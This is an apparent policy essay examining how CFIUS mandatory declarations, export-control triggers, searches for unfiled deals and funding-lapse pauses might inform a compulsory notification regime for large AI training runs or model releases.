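# Mandatory filing and the search for unfiled deals in US investment review as precedents for compulsory AI notification

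## From voluntary to compulsory filing in US foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of US government departments that examines foreign investments in American businesses, and some purchases of land, for risks to national security. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it, and the other members include the heads of the Departments of Defense, State, Commerce and Justice. For most of the committee's history, companies could choose whether to report a deal to it. In 2018 Congress made reporting compulsory for some deals and ordered the committee to set up a process for finding unreported ones.

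Governments have a similar problem with artificial intelligence. A developer can carry out a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, in its own data centres, and officials may learn of it only if the company tells them. Governments could require developers to report large training runs or upcoming releases. CFIUS already combines compulsory filing with a search for unfiled deals, but Congress designed it for foreign investment. A deal has a buyer, a seller and a closing date, whereas a training run happens inside one company. The government can also order a buyer to sell again, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to copy. The question is therefore which parts of the investment system could support a duty on AI developers: the filing, the rule that decides who must file, the search, the penalties, or the legal authority for all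 of them.

### What the committee can do

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, when oil-exporting countries had a great deal of money and Americans worried about what they would buy with it. The committee could do little more than watch and advise. Heath Tarbert, who oversaw CFIUS at the Treasury from 2017 to 2019, calls this first version a "silent monitor" in *Modernizing CFIUS* (2021), which also gives the fullest insider's account of the later reforms. In 1988 Congress, uneasy about Japanese purchases of American companies, gave the President the power to block a foreign takeover or order the buyer to sell what it had bought.

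A case usually begins with a filing from the buyer and the seller. Officials consider who the buyer is, what the American business has that could do damage in the wrong hands, and how bad the damage could be. They clear the deal if they find no unresolved risk or if another law already deals with the risk. If conditions could contain the risk, CFIUS can negotiate or impose them. *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, gives examples that include limits on who may enter a facility or see a technology, and a government right to object to certain business decisions. If no condition would be enough, CFIUS can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide. To block it, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign party might act to impair national security, and must also find that no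 other law gives adequate authority to deal with the threat.

Presidents rarely prohibit deals. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists 11 presidential prohibitions since 1990, two of which the government ultimately did not enforce. In 2025 the committee reviewed 347 filings and adopted conditions or similar measures in 25 cases. Parties abandoned seven deals that year because CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its terms. The committee therefore exerts nearly all of its influence through bargaining, which parties engage in because the President could block the deal.

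### Why companies filed when they did not have to

Until 2018, nobody had to file with CFIUS, but companies did so in growing numbers. CFIUS reviewed fewer than 100 cases a year in 2009 and 2010, according to Tarbert, and 238 in 2017, according to GAO.

Companies filed voluntarily to get the safe harbour. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, neither the committee nor the President will reopen it, except in narrow cases. The CFIUS annual report for 2025 gives as examples a material misstatement by the parties and a material breach of the conditions they agreed to. A deal that nobody filed has no such protection, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it stays open to review, and to a possible order to divest, indefinitely. A buyer who doesn't file avoids months of questions, but officials may review the deal years later, after the buyer has paid for the company and combined the two businesses.

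The president can order a deal undone years after it closes. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese-owned firm Suirui International to give up Jupiter Systems, a maker of audiovisual equipment it had bought in 2020. Suirui did not comply, and the Justice Department went to court to enforce the order. *CFIUS at 50* (2026), a review of the committee's record by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, points out that a party negotiating after closing has little leverage, since undoing a finished deal costs far more than accepting conditions beforehand.

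The voluntary system thus depended on a real threat of later intervention, without which the safe harbour would have had no value. A developer that reported an AI training run to a government with no power over training would get no comparable benefit, because it would face no such threat. A legislature that wanted voluntary reports on the CFIUS pattern would first have to create the power to intervene.

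The bargain also appeals to some investors more than others. A manufacturer that plans to own a business for twenty years has good reason to accept the burden of filing in return for certainty. An investor that mainly wants to learn how a technology works may do so within months, and a later order to sell its shares would not remove that knowledge. The safe harbour gives this second investor little reason to file, although it is the one the government would most like to hear from.

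### What Congress thought was missing

By 2018, CFIUS was missing some deals because they fell outside its jurisdiction, and others because the parties did not file even though it had jurisdiction.

Under the 1988 law the committee could review only deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business, so a minority stake usually fell outside its reach, even if it came with a board seat or access to technical files. Tarbert, in *Testimony of the Honorable Heath P. Tarbert Assistant Secretary of the Treasury*, told the Senate Banking Committee in January 2018 that some parties might be deliberately structuring deals to fall just under the threshold, while others moved technology and know-how into joint ventures abroad. Tarbert also said that the purchase of a Silicon Valley start-up could now raise concerns as serious as the purchase of a defence company. Because the law covered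 only businesses, a foreign buyer could acquire bare land beside a military base without review. The same purchase would have been reviewable if the land had a lemonade stand on it, since the stand would have counted as a business.

At a hearing that month, printed as the Senate Banking Committee's *CFIUS Reform* (2019), Senator John Cornyn, a sponsor of the reform bill, argued that China was using minority stakes in early-stage technology companies to obtain intellectual property, trade secrets and key staff. He said export controls did not help because the technologies were too new to be on the control lists. The committee's chairman, Mike Crapo, credited much of the push for reform to a study produced for a Pentagon unit that works with start-ups. The study had highlighted that the government neither monitored nor restricted venture investing.

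Unfiled deals posed a different problem, because CFIUS had the power to review them but lacked information about them. GAO warned in February 2018 that a risky deal could go unreviewed if the parties didn't file and nobody in government noticed it. Finding such deals takes staff, and between 2011 and 2016 the number of deals under review rose by 55 percent while the number of staff assigned to them rose by 11 percent. Officials told GAO that they could handle every case that was filed, but many doubted that they could also search for unfiled ones. Thousands of transactions a year involve foreign parties, and the officials disagreed about how many were worth examining.

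The public evidence that serious deals were escaping review was not very strong. Tarbert testified only that parties "may be" structuring deals to avoid review, and the later article says only that CFIUS "surmised" it. Crapo opened the hearing by hoping to learn how many deals were circumventing CFIUS and whether any had already transferred critical technology, which suggests that the senators did not have a figure. Cornyn relied partly on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. GAO relied on interviews with officials and 16 outside experts, and cautioned that their views could not be generalized. The gap in the law was documented, but the belief that serious deals were passing through it rested largely on suspicion. This was probably unavoidable, because a government that requires no filings and has too few people to search for unfiled deals cannot count what it has missed. Legislators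 considering a reporting duty for AI face much the same lack of evidence.

Critics called the bill regulatory overreach, argued that export controls already addressed the problem, or predicted that it would overwhelm the committee with paperwork. The last concern had some support inside government. The officials and experts GAO interviewed were divided on whether CFIUS should have to review every deal within its authority, but they agreed that some of the changes under discussion would probably add to a workload that already strained the staff.

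Congress passed a more selective law. The U.S. Congress' *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018), known as FIRRMA, passed the Senate by 87 votes to 10 and the House by 359 to 54 as part of a defence bill. It let CFIUS review deals that had been outside its powers, including certain minority stakes in businesses involved in sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data, and land deals near sensitive sites. FIRRMA also made two changes to address deals that CFIUS could already review but never heard about.

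One change was compulsory filing. Parties to some deals must now submit a declaration, a form that normally runs to no more than five pages, before closing. This applies to certain investments backed by a foreign government and certain investments in companies that work with critical technologies, which the law defines mainly through export control lists. The other change requires the committee to "establish a process to identify" deals that nobody filed, so far as information about them is reasonably available. If nobody checked for unfiled deals, mostly the companies already inclined to file would comply. The search also works better when failing to file breaks a rule.

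Congress required filings for only some of the deals that CFIUS may review. Outside the compulsory categories, filing is still voluntary, and parties can either file to seek the safe harbour or leave their deal open to review indefinitely. A government could likewise reserve the power to examine many AI models while requiring reports on only a few.

### Reporting, waiting and asking permission

The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020) records that some policymakers wanted to go further than FIRRMA did, with a mandatory approval process for some transactions. Compulsory approval is much more demanding than compulsory filing, and the same distinction applies to the rules for AI.

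An AI model is a very large set of numbers. In a training run, computers repeatedly make small adjustments to those numbers, using a large amount of data, until the model performs well. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip actually performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days use about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, though each law defines the term in its own way.

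A model is released when its developer lets outsiders use it, either through a product or by publishing the model's weights so that anyone can run it. A company may use a model internally well before that, so a report tied to release will reach the government later than one tied to training, possibly much later.

Now suppose a developer is about to start a large run.

Under a plain duty to notify, an AI developer reports a training run to the government but does not need to wait for a reply before starting it. The report may be due before, during or after the run. The government learns about the run and perhaps gains time to use whatever other powers it has.

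Under a duty to notify and wait, the developer must report a run and then wait a fixed period before starting it. If the government does nothing in that time, the run may begin, so it is up to officials to act before the period ends. Compulsory filing at CFIUS is a duty of this kind. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons*, the rule that put much of FIRRMA into effect in 2020, discusses declarations due 30 days before a deal completes. The committee may respond to a declaration by telling the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the short form alone. They can then file the longer form, or close without the safe harbour and accept the risk.

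Under a licence requirement, the developer may not start until the government approves, so silence blocks the work instead of allowing it. Export controls work this way for items that need a licence, since the exporter must have permission before transferring the goods or know-how to a foreign buyer.

In practice, a waiting period can become more like a licence requirement if the law allows it to be paused. FIRRMA pauses the committee's deadlines whenever Congress fails to fund the government. According to CFIUS, funding lapses in 2025 paused them for more than 120 days in total and also delayed its acceptance of new cases. If an AI law set a 30-day wait with the same rule, a lapse of that length could make a developer wait five months, mostly while the reviewing office was unstaffed.

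## What must be declared, when, and what happens next

The parties to a foreign investment must work out themselves whether they have to declare it. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the government's online text of section 800.401 of the CFIUS regulations, contains two triggers, either of which makes a declaration mandatory. The first covers critical technology deals in which sending the technology to the investor would require a US export licence or similar authorization. The second covers buyers in which a foreign government holds a large stake.

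### When a foreign government stands behind the buyer

The government trigger applies only to purchases of American businesses that work with critical technologies, some kinds of critical infrastructure, or sensitive personal data. The buyer must be acquiring at least 25 percent of the votes in the business, and the national or regional governments of a single foreign state must hold at least 49 percent of the votes in the buyer. If the buyer is a fund run by a general partner (the firm that manages the investors' money), only the government's share of the general partner counts. A foreign government can therefore supply most of a fund's money without setting off this trigger.

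eCFR's *Substantial interest*, the definition behind these percentages, includes an example of ownership through several companies. Corporation A, a foreign company, is buying 30 percent of a sensitive American business. Corporation B owns 51 percent of A, and a foreign government owns 75 percent of B. The regulation treats a parent as holding 100 percent of its subsidiary. Because B is A's parent, the government's share of A counts as 75 percent, and the parties must file. Multiplying the actual stakes, 0.75 × 0.51, would give the government only 38.25 percent of A, which is below the limit.

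Suppose instead that B owns only 49 percent of A and is not its parent. The parties then do multiply the stakes, get 0.75 × 0.49, or 36.75 percent, and have no duty to file under this trigger. The figure that counts in law has dropped by more than 38 percentage points, although the government's proportional stake has dropped by one and a half.

Parties can do this calculation from ownership records, without judging what the investor intends. They can also structure a deal to fall just below the threshold. CFIUS may still be able to review such a deal, since its authority covers many deals that parties don't have to declare. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, CFIUS's jurisdiction also extends to arrangements designed to evade the law.

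Some deals that meet a trigger are exempt. Funds managed exclusively by an American general partner can be exempt from both triggers if foreign investors on the fund's advisory bodies stay within set limits. The government trigger also does not cover "excepted" states. CFIUS has named Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, citing their intelligence and defence ties with the United States. The committee may waive the filing requirement for a state-linked investor that has cooperated with it before and can show that its government does not direct its investments. It granted no such waivers in 2025.

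### The form and the deadline

The buyer and the American business normally file together through an online system, without a fee. Under CFIUS's *Submission Instructions*, the chief executive of each party, or someone the party has authorised, must certify the contents. If only one side files and officials find the information inadequate, they can ask for a longer filing called a notice.

The declaration is short but covers 24 items, listed in CustomsMobile's *Mandatory declarations*, a copy of the neighbouring regulations on a customs website. They include ordinary facts about the deal, such as its value, financing and expected closing date. The parties must also state what the buyer will be able to learn or influence, including whether it will see non-public technical information, get a board seat or the right to observe meetings, or have a say in decisions about sensitive technology or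 data. The American business gives the location of every site, its recent government contracts and the export control classification of any critical technology it works with. The buyer supplies charts of its owners, including any government among them.

The parties already have nearly all of this information or have written it into their contract. A developer that had to report a training run in advance would know how many chips it planned to use and for how long, but it could only guess what the finished model would be able to do. A report made just before release could describe a model that the developer had already tested. The CFIUS rules require parties to tell officials promptly about any material change while the case is pending, and an AI rule would probably need that duty even more.

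The parties must file at least 30 days before the deal's completion date. The period was 45 days under the pilot programme that introduced compulsory declarations in November 2018, according to CustomsMobile. For a deal that closes in stages, the completion date is the day the parties first transfer any interest or right that brings the deal within CFIUS's jurisdiction. If an investor buys a security that later converts into shares, the parties must file at least 30 days before the investor acquires control or the relevant access and rights, which may be long after it pays.

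AI developers also introduce models in stages, often from internal use to a few customers and then to everyone, so a duty to report "before release" would leave it unclear which step counts. The investment rule suggests setting the deadline by counting back from the first step that creates the risk the legislature wants to address.

### Thirty days and four answers

The committee has 30 days to assess a declaration, starting after a Treasury official called the Staff Chairperson has checked that it is complete and circulated it to the other departments. These steps took 6.87 days on average in 2025, up from 4.2, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026). Parties that file exactly 30 days before closing can therefore lawfully close about a week before the committee's answer is due. They can avoid this by making clearance a condition of the deal.

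During the assessment, the parties have two business days to answer any question, unless officials give them longer. If they miss that deadline, or if new information contradicts what they filed, officials can reject the declaration. The parties then can't close the deal until 30 days after they resubmit, unless the Staff Chairperson lets them close sooner.

CFIUS has four possible answers:

- It can clear the deal, which brings the safe harbour.
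- It can ask for a notice, if it has reason to believe that the deal may raise national security considerations.
- It can tell the parties that it is unable to reach a conclusion on the short form. Practitioners call this the "shoulder shrug", as Mitchell and Dumbacher (2026), in *CFIUS Un-Tolled*, note.
- It can start a review itself, without waiting for the parties to file a notice. It has never done this in response to a declaration.

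The parties can close at once if the Committee clears the deal or says it cannot reach a decision from the declaration alone. None of the four possible responses is a refusal, and a deal that needs conditions has to go through a full notice. The review then takes up to 45 days, and any investigation usually takes no more than another 45. A deal that starts with a declaration can spend 120 days under examination, not counting the time officials take to accept each filing, any extension, or the President's 15 days.

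Simple cases rarely finish before the 30-day assessment period ends. In 2025, the median assessment took 30.0 days and the average 30.1. If an AI office had a 30-day window, developers would be wise to plan for the full wait.

### What the filing figures can show

The committee's annual report for 2025 gives the outcome of declarations in each year since they began. The last column is calculated from its figures.

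| Year | Declarations | Cleared | Notice requested | No conclusion | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 10% |
| 2019 | 94 | 35 | 26 | 32 | 37% |
| 2020 | 126 | 81 | 28 | 16 | 64% |
| 2021 | 164 | 120 | 30 | 12 | 73% |
| 2022 | 154 | 90 | 50 | 14 | 58% |
| 2023 | 109 | 83 | 20 | 6 | 76% |
| 2024 | 116 | 91 | 17 | 7 | 78% |
| 2025 | 140 | 92 | 36 | 11 | 66% |

Compulsion may explain some of the rise from 20 declarations to 140, but the form was also new. The pilot programme did not begin until November 2018, and until 2020 parties could use declarations for only a limited range of deals. Since then the yearly number has moved between 109 and 164 without a clear trend.

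Most of these filings were also voluntary. In 2025 the parties stated that 51 of the 140 declarations were mandatory, so companies apparently chose to file the other 89. The short form is free and quick, and it can lead to the safe harbour, so it attracts companies that expect no trouble.

The 51 mandatory declarations are not all the compulsory filings either, because parties that must declare a deal may submit a notice instead. Congress requires CFIUS to report how many declarations were mandatory but does not require the same count for notices. The uncounted cases may well be the more serious ones. Chinese investors, who can expect close scrutiny, filed only 5 declarations in 2025 but 33 notices, though the 33 notices include some deals more than once because parties withdrew and refiled them.

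Judging what the duty to declare achieved would require knowing how many of the 51 deals the parties would otherwise not have reported, and how many of those deserved a closer look. The table shows neither number because it combines the outcomes of mandatory and voluntary declarations. If almost all of the 36 requests for a notice followed voluntary declarations by companies that expected questions, the duty brought in very little that worried officials. It is equally possible that most of the requests concerned the 51 deals, which would make the duty look well targeted. Separate outcomes for the two groups would help, although they still would not show who would have stayed silent without the duty. A legislature writing an AI reporting law could require that breakdown from the start.

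A request for a notice doesn't reliably indicate danger, either. Requests more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 17 to 36, while the number of clearances barely changed. The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that the committee may have become more selective, but also that the shutdown may have left it short of time and staff. Even among deals filed as notices, CFIUS's *Filing Guidance* reports that the committee cleared 95 percent between 2022 and 2024, and attached conditions to only 13 percent.

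### Filing without knowing whether you have to

CFIUS does not issue advisory opinions, so a company that is unsure whether its deal requires a filing cannot get a ruling. Parties may consult CFIUS staff beforehand, but the staff's advice is not binding. The committee will comment on a draft notice but not on a draft declaration.

A company that wrongly fails to file risks a fine, so the cautious course in a doubtful case is to file. The government therefore sees more deals, but officials also have to assess some that the law was not meant to cover. Some of the 51 "mandatory" declarations may have been for such deals. The committee has a reason to refuse to give opinions, because a reliable opinion on a complicated deal would require much of the same information as a declaration and nearly as much work.

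That reason is weaker for AI. Only a few companies carry out the largest training runs, and the same questions about what counts would come up repeatedly. An office that published its answers could spare itself and the developers many unnecessary filings.

The Treasury is trying to reduce the burden on investors who file often. According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026), it has been testing a Known Investor Program since mid-2025, in which eligible investors supply detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that officials expect to introduce the fast track in 2027. A similar program would suit AI developers well, because a company could keep one up-to-date file on its ownership, security and computing facilities, and report only on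 the new model each time.

### When the clock stops

Three gaps in government funding paused CFIUS deadlines for more than 120 days in total. Only the first, from 1 October to 12 November, fell in 2025. The second lasted four days. The third lasted 76 days, from 14 February to 30 April, and affected only the Department of Homeland Security, but it paused the deadlines on every case because that department is a member of CFIUS. The Treasury's CFIUS staff have separate funding and could keep working.

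The pause applied only to the government. Freshfields' *U.S. Government Shutdown* (2025), a law firm's guide for investors, explains that parties still had to make compulsory filings at least 30 days before closing. After that they could close without an answer, but CFIUS might later find the filing incomplete or demand changes. CFIUS accepted no new filings during the 76-day gap. A company that submitted a complete declaration on 1 March 2026 could therefore have closed its deal on 31 March, before the assessment had begun.

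During the first shutdown, Eichelberger (2025) reported in *CFIUS backup means higher fees, opportunity costs for foreign investment* that the delays were forcing some companies to consider closing deals without the government's sign-off. CFIUS leaves the stopped days out of its published averages, so they do not capture the disruption. Kirkland & Ellis argue that the next annual report would be much more useful if it quantified the effect on clearance times.

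The delay also outlasts the shutdown. When funding returned, Freshfields' *CFIUS Review Resumes Following DHS Funding* (2026) predicted a backlog until the autumn, with more declarations ending in either no decision or a request for a notice. Mitchell and Dumbacher point out that officials need only act "promptly" on a new declaration, which could allow them to spread out the starting dates. A 30-day limit gives the parties little certainty if officials have some choice over when it starts.

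If an AI law copied these rules, a developer could report that it will release a model in 30 days and then, if the government shut down, release it on schedule without any official having examined the report. CFIUS could still act on a finished deal, and a government with the right powers could order a developer to withdraw a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but neither remedy would work for published weights.

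The law could also pause the developer's waiting period, but the wait would then work like a licence requirement until the shutdown ended.

Secure funding would prevent some of this, but as the third gap shows, funding the lead agency isn't enough if a lapse at any other member stops the clock. A single office with its own budget would be less exposed. Fees could pay for it, though CFIUS charges them only for notices, not for declarations. The law could also keep both clocks running through a shutdown and let a small emergency staff hold back a particular release for a stated reason, so that most developers would wait no longer than usual.

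## How export control lists decide which deals must be declared

Ownership records usually show whether a foreign government has a stake in a buyer. The critical technology trigger takes more work to apply, because the parties must classify what the American business makes and then find out whether the business would need US government permission to send that technology to the investor. For almost two years, the Treasury instead used a test based on the company's industry. Its reasons for dropping that test are useful to anyone deciding which AI developers should have to report.

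### Twenty-seven industries

FIRRMA let CFIUS try out parts of the law in temporary pilot programmes before the full rules were ready. The Treasury started one for critical technologies on 10 November 2018, a month after announcing it and without first taking public comments. The Treasury Department's *Determination and Temporary Provisions Pertaining to a Pilot Program* (2018) gives two reasons for the haste: some foreign investors were able and willing to buy stakes to learn about critical technologies or influence decisions about them, and technology in some industries was changing quickly.

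The programme applied to deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business, and to smaller stakes that came with non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in decisions about the technology. In one of the rule's examples, a 4 percent stake with the right to observe board meetings was enough.

The business had to pass a two-part test. It had to produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop a critical technology, and it had to either use that technology in its work in one of 27 listed industries or have designed it specifically for one of them. The Treasury identified the industries by their codes in the North American Industry Classification System, which federal agencies use to sort businesses for economic statistics. Twenty-four of the 27 were branches of manufacturing, such as aircraft, semiconductors, batteries, ball bearings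 and petrochemicals. The other three were nuclear power generation and research in nanotechnology and biotechnology. Software development was not on the list, so an AI company with a critical technology had to file only if the technology served one of the listed industries.

The Treasury exempted no country, so a British buyer and a Chinese buyer of the same bearing factory had the same duty to file. It wanted a full picture of foreign investment in these industries and believed investors who might raise concerns were getting better at disguising their investments, for example by investing through companies in other countries.

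When the main FIRRMA rules took effect on 13 February 2020, the U.S. Department of the Treasury kept the industry test but said it expected to replace it. Commenters had complained that it was hard to work out whether a business had the required connection to a listed industry. Some opposed any compulsory filing based on critical technologies. Others wanted to limit it to "emerging and foundational" technologies, which the Commerce Department was supposed to define, or to exclude biotechnology or non-sensitive encryption software. In response, the Treasury exempted some investors and some encryption technology. It put off a proposal to waive filing for "trusted investors" until it had more data.

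Much of the difficulty came from the codes. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2020) pointed out that there is no definitive way to determine a business's code. A company's "primary" code may not cover everything it does, and many companies had little experience of choosing one. Similar companies could therefore reach different conclusions about whether they had to file, and CFIUS had no authoritative register to check their choices against.

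### The switch to export licences

The Treasury explained its replacement test in a proposed rule published that May in the Federal Register (2020). Export control offices already decide, on national security grounds, which items need a licence for which countries and users. CFIUS could use those decisions to require filings based on both the technology and the investor. Officials expected the change to add little work, because companies with critical technologies "are already aware, or should be aware" of the controls on their products.

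That expectation is reasonable for an established exporter, which must classify its products to export them. A start-up that has sold only to American customers may never have classified its products, and start-ups were a large part of the reason for the reform. The Treasury asked for comments on how the change would affect small businesses and received none.

The new test took effect on 15 October 2020. The law firm Morgan Lewis observed in *CFIUS Says Farewell to NAICS, Hello to Export Licensing in Mandatory Declarations* that the test could cover companies in any industry but would apply to fewer investors and countries. Later filings suggest that a fixed list of industries would have become outdated. According to Kirkland & Ellis, the largest group of American businesses in critical technology cases was machinery makers in 2022, computer and electronics makers in 2023, and professional,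 scientific and technical services in 2024 and 2025. The old list included only nanotechnology and biotechnology research from that last sector.

In August 2026, the regulations on eCFR still included an example based on the industry test. In it, a company has no duty to file because it did not design its product for an industry in "appendix B", the list that the Treasury deleted in 2020. The examples only illustrate the rules and cannot change them, but a company that relied on this one could wrongly decide not to file.

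### How the present test works

The parties start with what the American company makes. The current definition, eCFR's *Critical technologies*, combines lists that several agencies keep. It includes military goods and services, specialised nuclear equipment, nuclear facilities, and certain dangerous biological agents and toxins. Items on the Commerce Control List, which covers "dual-use" (civilian and military) goods, software and know-how, count if the United States controls them under arrangements with other countries, or for reasons of regional stability or secret listening. Items that Commerce controls only for anti-terrorism reasons do not count. The definition also includes the emerging and foundational technologies that Commerce controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed together with FIRRMA.

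A company counts as having critical technology only if it makes, designs, tests or develops a controlled item, so just using a controlled machine is not enough. The Treasury says that checking whether a component has the right shape and fits is not "testing" it. It also says that a company that has stopped making a critical technology still counts if it keeps the ability to make it.

The parties normally classify the technology as of the day they sign a binding agreement. If the government adds it to a control list between signing and closing, they do not have to declare the deal. The Treasury added this provision because a commenter pointed out that changes to export controls can take effect immediately. A training run can last for months, so an AI notification law would need a similar provision for runs already under way when its trigger changes.

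Once the parties have identified a critical technology, they ask whether the company would need a US regulatory authorization to export it to the investor. This means a licence or similar approval under the rules for military, dual-use or nuclear exports. They treat the investor as the end user and apply the rules based on its principal place of business or, for an individual, nationality. The parties must declare the deal if any of the company's critical technologies would need authorization.

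The parties must file if sending the company's technology to the investor would require an export licence, even if nobody plans to export it and it never leaves the laboratory. The Treasury Department's *CFIUS Final Regulations Revising Declaration Requirement for Certain Critical Technology Transactions* (2020) calls this "hypothetical export activity". The filing rule uses the licence requirement as a measure of how much the government would worry about that investor obtaining that technology. If the company later shares controlled technology with the investor, the export rules apply separately.

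The parties then ask the same question about anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the votes in the investor, directly or through other companies. Otherwise, a company in a country that needs a licence could avoid the duty by investing through a subsidiary in a country that does not. One commenter proposed a 50 percent threshold, but the U.S. Department of the Treasury rejected it because a holder with less than half of the votes could still have significant influence over the American business and its technology. If a general partner runs the investing fund, the parties look for holdings of 25 percent or more in the general partner. They must add together the stakes of foreign holders who are related, belong to the same foreign government, or have arranged to act together. Such arrangements can be informal, so ownership records alone may not reveal them.

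Finally, the parties check for a licence exception. *License Exceptions*, part of the rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines this as permission to export, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise need a licence. CFIUS disregards most of these exceptions, so the parties may have to declare a deal even when the company could lawfully send the technology to the investor without a licence.

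Three exceptions remove the duty to declare a deal. One covers certain encryption products, another covers certain "unrestricted" technology and software, and the third, called strategic trade authorization, covers some exports to close partners of the United States. Every technology and person in the test must qualify for at least one exception and must already have met any condition that applies before an export.

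Some investors are exempt from mandatory filing whatever the export licence rules require, including "excepted investors", who have sufficiently close ties to one of the four excepted states. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS's ECRA Delay Not Significantly Hampering CFIUS Efforts, Lawyers Say* (2021), the trade lawyer Adelicia Cliffe described Canadian and British buyers who had used this exemption for deals they would otherwise have had to file. Some of Cliffe's clients who had previously filed voluntarily as a precaution were now comfortable not filing.

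### Two investors in one company

Suppose a company in Ohio makes a laser that counts as a critical technology, and the Commerce Department requires a licence to export it to China but not to Japan. A Japanese firm and a Chinese firm each offer to buy 10 percent of the company and would each get a board seat. No government owns any part of either firm, and no shareholder owns 25 percent or more of the Japanese firm.

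CFIUS has jurisdiction over both deals because each investor would get a board seat in a critical technology business. Only the parties to the Chinese deal must file, because the company would need a licence to send the laser to China. The Japanese deal can close without a filing, although CFIUS may still review it.

The industry test would have treated the two investors alike. Both deals would have required a filing if the company had designed the laser for one of the 27 industries, and neither would have if the laser had no connection to any of them.

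If a Chinese company owns 30 percent of the Japanese firm, the parties to the Japanese deal must file too, because the Chinese company holds more than 25 percent and exporting the laser to it would require a licence. If it owned 24 percent, its stake would not require them to file.

The answer can also depend on a company further up the ownership chain. Suppose the 30 percent stake belongs to a holding company in Singapore, and a Chinese company owns 60 percent of that holding company. The laser could also go to Singapore without a licence. But because the rule treats a parent as holding 100 percent of its subsidiary, the Chinese company's interest in the Japanese firm counts as the full 30 percent, and the parties must file.

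This method requires a foreign investor, because whether a licence would be needed depends on the investor's country. When a domestic developer trains a model for its own use, there is no such investor. An AI notification law could still classify technology against a list that specialists maintain, but it would need another way to decide which developers of a listed technology must report.

### When the list is late

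The CFIUS filing trigger changes whenever export controls do, so CFIUS doesn't have to maintain its own list of sensitive technologies. In August 2022, for example, Commerce placed controls on software for designing a new type of transistor. Companies developing that software then counted as critical technology businesses in later deals, even though the CFIUS regulations hadn't changed. *"Emerging and Foundational Technologies" Update*, from the law firm Linklaters, describes several new export controls that widened the CFIUS definition of critical technology in this way.

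The weakness is that CFIUS must wait for Commerce to update its control lists. In 2018 Congress told Commerce to identify emerging and foundational technologies that were essential to national security and not already controlled, but it defined neither term. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, traces Commerce's progress. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began in November 2018 by publishing 45 sample technologies in 14 categories, including AI, and received 246 responses. The expert committee meant to help did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020. BIS asked the public how to define "foundational" in August 2020, two years after the law passed, and received 54 comments. By June 2021 it had finished neither list.

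In 2022 BIS stopped distinguishing "emerging" from "foundational" technologies and chose to call them all "Section 1758 technologies." BIS had found that sorting technologies into categories sometimes delayed the controls, according to *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Representative Michael McCaul objected that foundational technologies might now escape control. BIS had still not identified any foundational technologies, as Morrison Foerster noted in *Commerce Department Plan to Nix "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies Distinction*.

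Few new listings followed the change. BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*, the bureau's tally, shows 47 controls under section 1758, nine of them from August 2022 or later. The most recent, from December 2024, covers machines that make peptides. These totals are a rough guide, since 24 of the entries are precursor chemicals that BIS added on a single day. Commerce can also control items under its other powers, and many of those items count as critical technologies too.

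Only one of the 47 entries concerned AI directly. In January 2020 BIS placed a temporary control on software designed to train a type of neural network to analyse satellite images and similar data. It renewed the control twice while the United States sought agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The group did not reach consensus, and the control expired in January 2023. The other 46 entries came through Wassenaar or a similar group for chemical and biological items, so CFIUS had in practice been waiting for foreign governments as well as for Commerce.

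The same BIS page reproduces an August 2026 government list of critical and emerging technologies, which includes "Super intelligence (SI) and autonomy". That list sets strategic priorities and does not control exports, so including a technology on it does not make a CFIUS filing compulsory. Commerce has separately tried to control the weights of the most advanced AI models.

The harm the delay did to CFIUS is disputed. Rafaelof argued that it left the committee without guidance Congress had intended it to have, and cited research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology showing that American AI start-ups attracted just over $17 billion of disclosed foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. Rafaelof thought that clear definitions would probably have made some of those deals subject to mandatory filing. But the $17 billion includes investment from every foreign country,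 and since October 2020 a listing has required filings only where an export licence would be necessary. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many risky deals CFIUS missed.

Trade lawyers who spoke to Export Compliance Daily in 2021 thought the effect was small. Scott Flicker believed CFIUS was probably seeing most of the advanced technology investments that would concern it. Chris Stagg, a former State Department export control official, pointed out that the committee's reviews were already broad and its staff were finding unfiled deals through press releases and company websites. Rafaelof's own account includes a case in which CFIUS acted without a finished list. In May 2020 it stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors.

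The lawyers know about deals that clients brought to them or that CFIUS had already noticed, so their knowledge of deals that escaped attention is limited. Flicker also made an important exception for minority investments in fields such as AI and advanced biotechnology, which CFIUS might see more often if Commerce added the technologies to its export control list.

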